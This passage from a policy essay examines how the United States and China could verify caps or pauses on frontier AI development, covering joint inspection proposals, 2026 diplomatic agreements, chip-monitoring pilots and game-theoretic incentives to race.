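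Under MIRI's draft, a Coalition Technical Body would carry out routine inspections and combine information from all members, while the United States and China would each verify the other's compliance separately. Members would pass intelligence to a special division that kept it confidential, because no agency would otherwise hand over a report that could expose its source. Scher and colleagues believe that both powers would insist on their own analysis regardless of the joint body's findings. This combination of joint and separate verification is the most convincing arrangement for a cap or a halt, and it also lets each country keep checking if the other blocks an inspection in the executive council. A notice rule or a waiting period inside one country needs only a national regulator and outside auditors.

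Politics also limits the choice. The US has rejected anything resembling a global regulator. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said in September 2026 that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China has been promoting a global organisation for AI cooperation and, Semafor reports, wants to set it up faster. Direct inspection between the two countries would suit the American position better, and an international agency would suit the Chinese one, although neither government has agreed to any inspection of its AI industry.

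### Where diplomacy stands

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold government talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the talks one of the summit's most important results, but warns that disputes over intent, access and verification could easily derail them.

In an open letter on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports 1,224 signatories and stresses that they asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

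Amodei's September essay asked for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported it, but governments did not. Alberto reports in the newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a Cold War playbook.

Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the term they agreed to use for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. Stan notes that the White House did not define "incident". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Either government could use the incident channel to ask about a suspicious data centre, which would be a modest start on the confirmation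 step above, but it would have no right to an answer.

In November, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

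The White House's agreement with AI companies, the Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, is not binding. On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. They will aim to have independent committees of their boards review compliance by 31 January 2027. These steps do not limit training, but they could give the United States auditors with experience of AI companies, which a notice rule or a waiting period would require.

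Researchers have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, discusses how to turn general goals into concrete, checkable claims. It describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The names suggest that the first relies on people examining a developer's work, the second on technical evidence that a claim is true, and the third on monitoring built into the computing hardware. If so, the three would depend on different things, as a layered system requires. Shih and colleagues stress that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, and they want both countries to trust the research behind them.

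### Should preparation start before there is an agreement?

While the United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals, their scientists jointly tested methods for monitoring nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite this as a step that helped later arms control. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test a power sensor or a network tap together on a few racks of ordinary chips, without risking either side's secrets.

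The monitoring tools need that time to develop. Amodo is building a pilot that re-runs computations on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100s so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it, and the team publishes the failures as well as the successes. A treaty would require monitoring sites thousands of times larger than these setups.

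Baker recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that let governments close its gaps quickly once they want to. Harack and colleagues likewise expect early research to reduce the cost of a later agreement and ease security concerns. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, favour steps that governments would not regret if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. A chip register is one such step, because it would also help to enforce export controls. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks preparation alone is not enough. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later.

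The case against expecting much from verification is that it can show whether a rival is restraining itself but cannot make either government want restraint. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10, losing it at 0, and an agreement that both sides keep at 6. If it puts its chance of winning at 80%, racing is worth 8, so it will refuse to sign even if inspections are perfect. At 50%, racing is worth 5, so it prefers the agreement, but only if it can check that the other side is complying.

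American policy currently looks more like the first. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the US would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian attributes this to a fear of losing that benchmark scores don't ease. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China, for its part, will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. If China valued such an agreement at only 2, even a 30% chance of winning would make racing look better.

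ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that the United States might not need China's consent. It estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and would slow down too. If that is right, the United States could adopt a waiting period or a moderate cap alone and verify it with national inspectors. But it could not stop for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

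A long halt therefore needs something that changes the two governments' interests, such as a scare that affects both or outside pressure. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions if China refuses a deal. The threat might work, but if it meant withholding chips or the machines that make them, it would, like today's export controls, encourage production in factories that foreign inspectors cannot enter.
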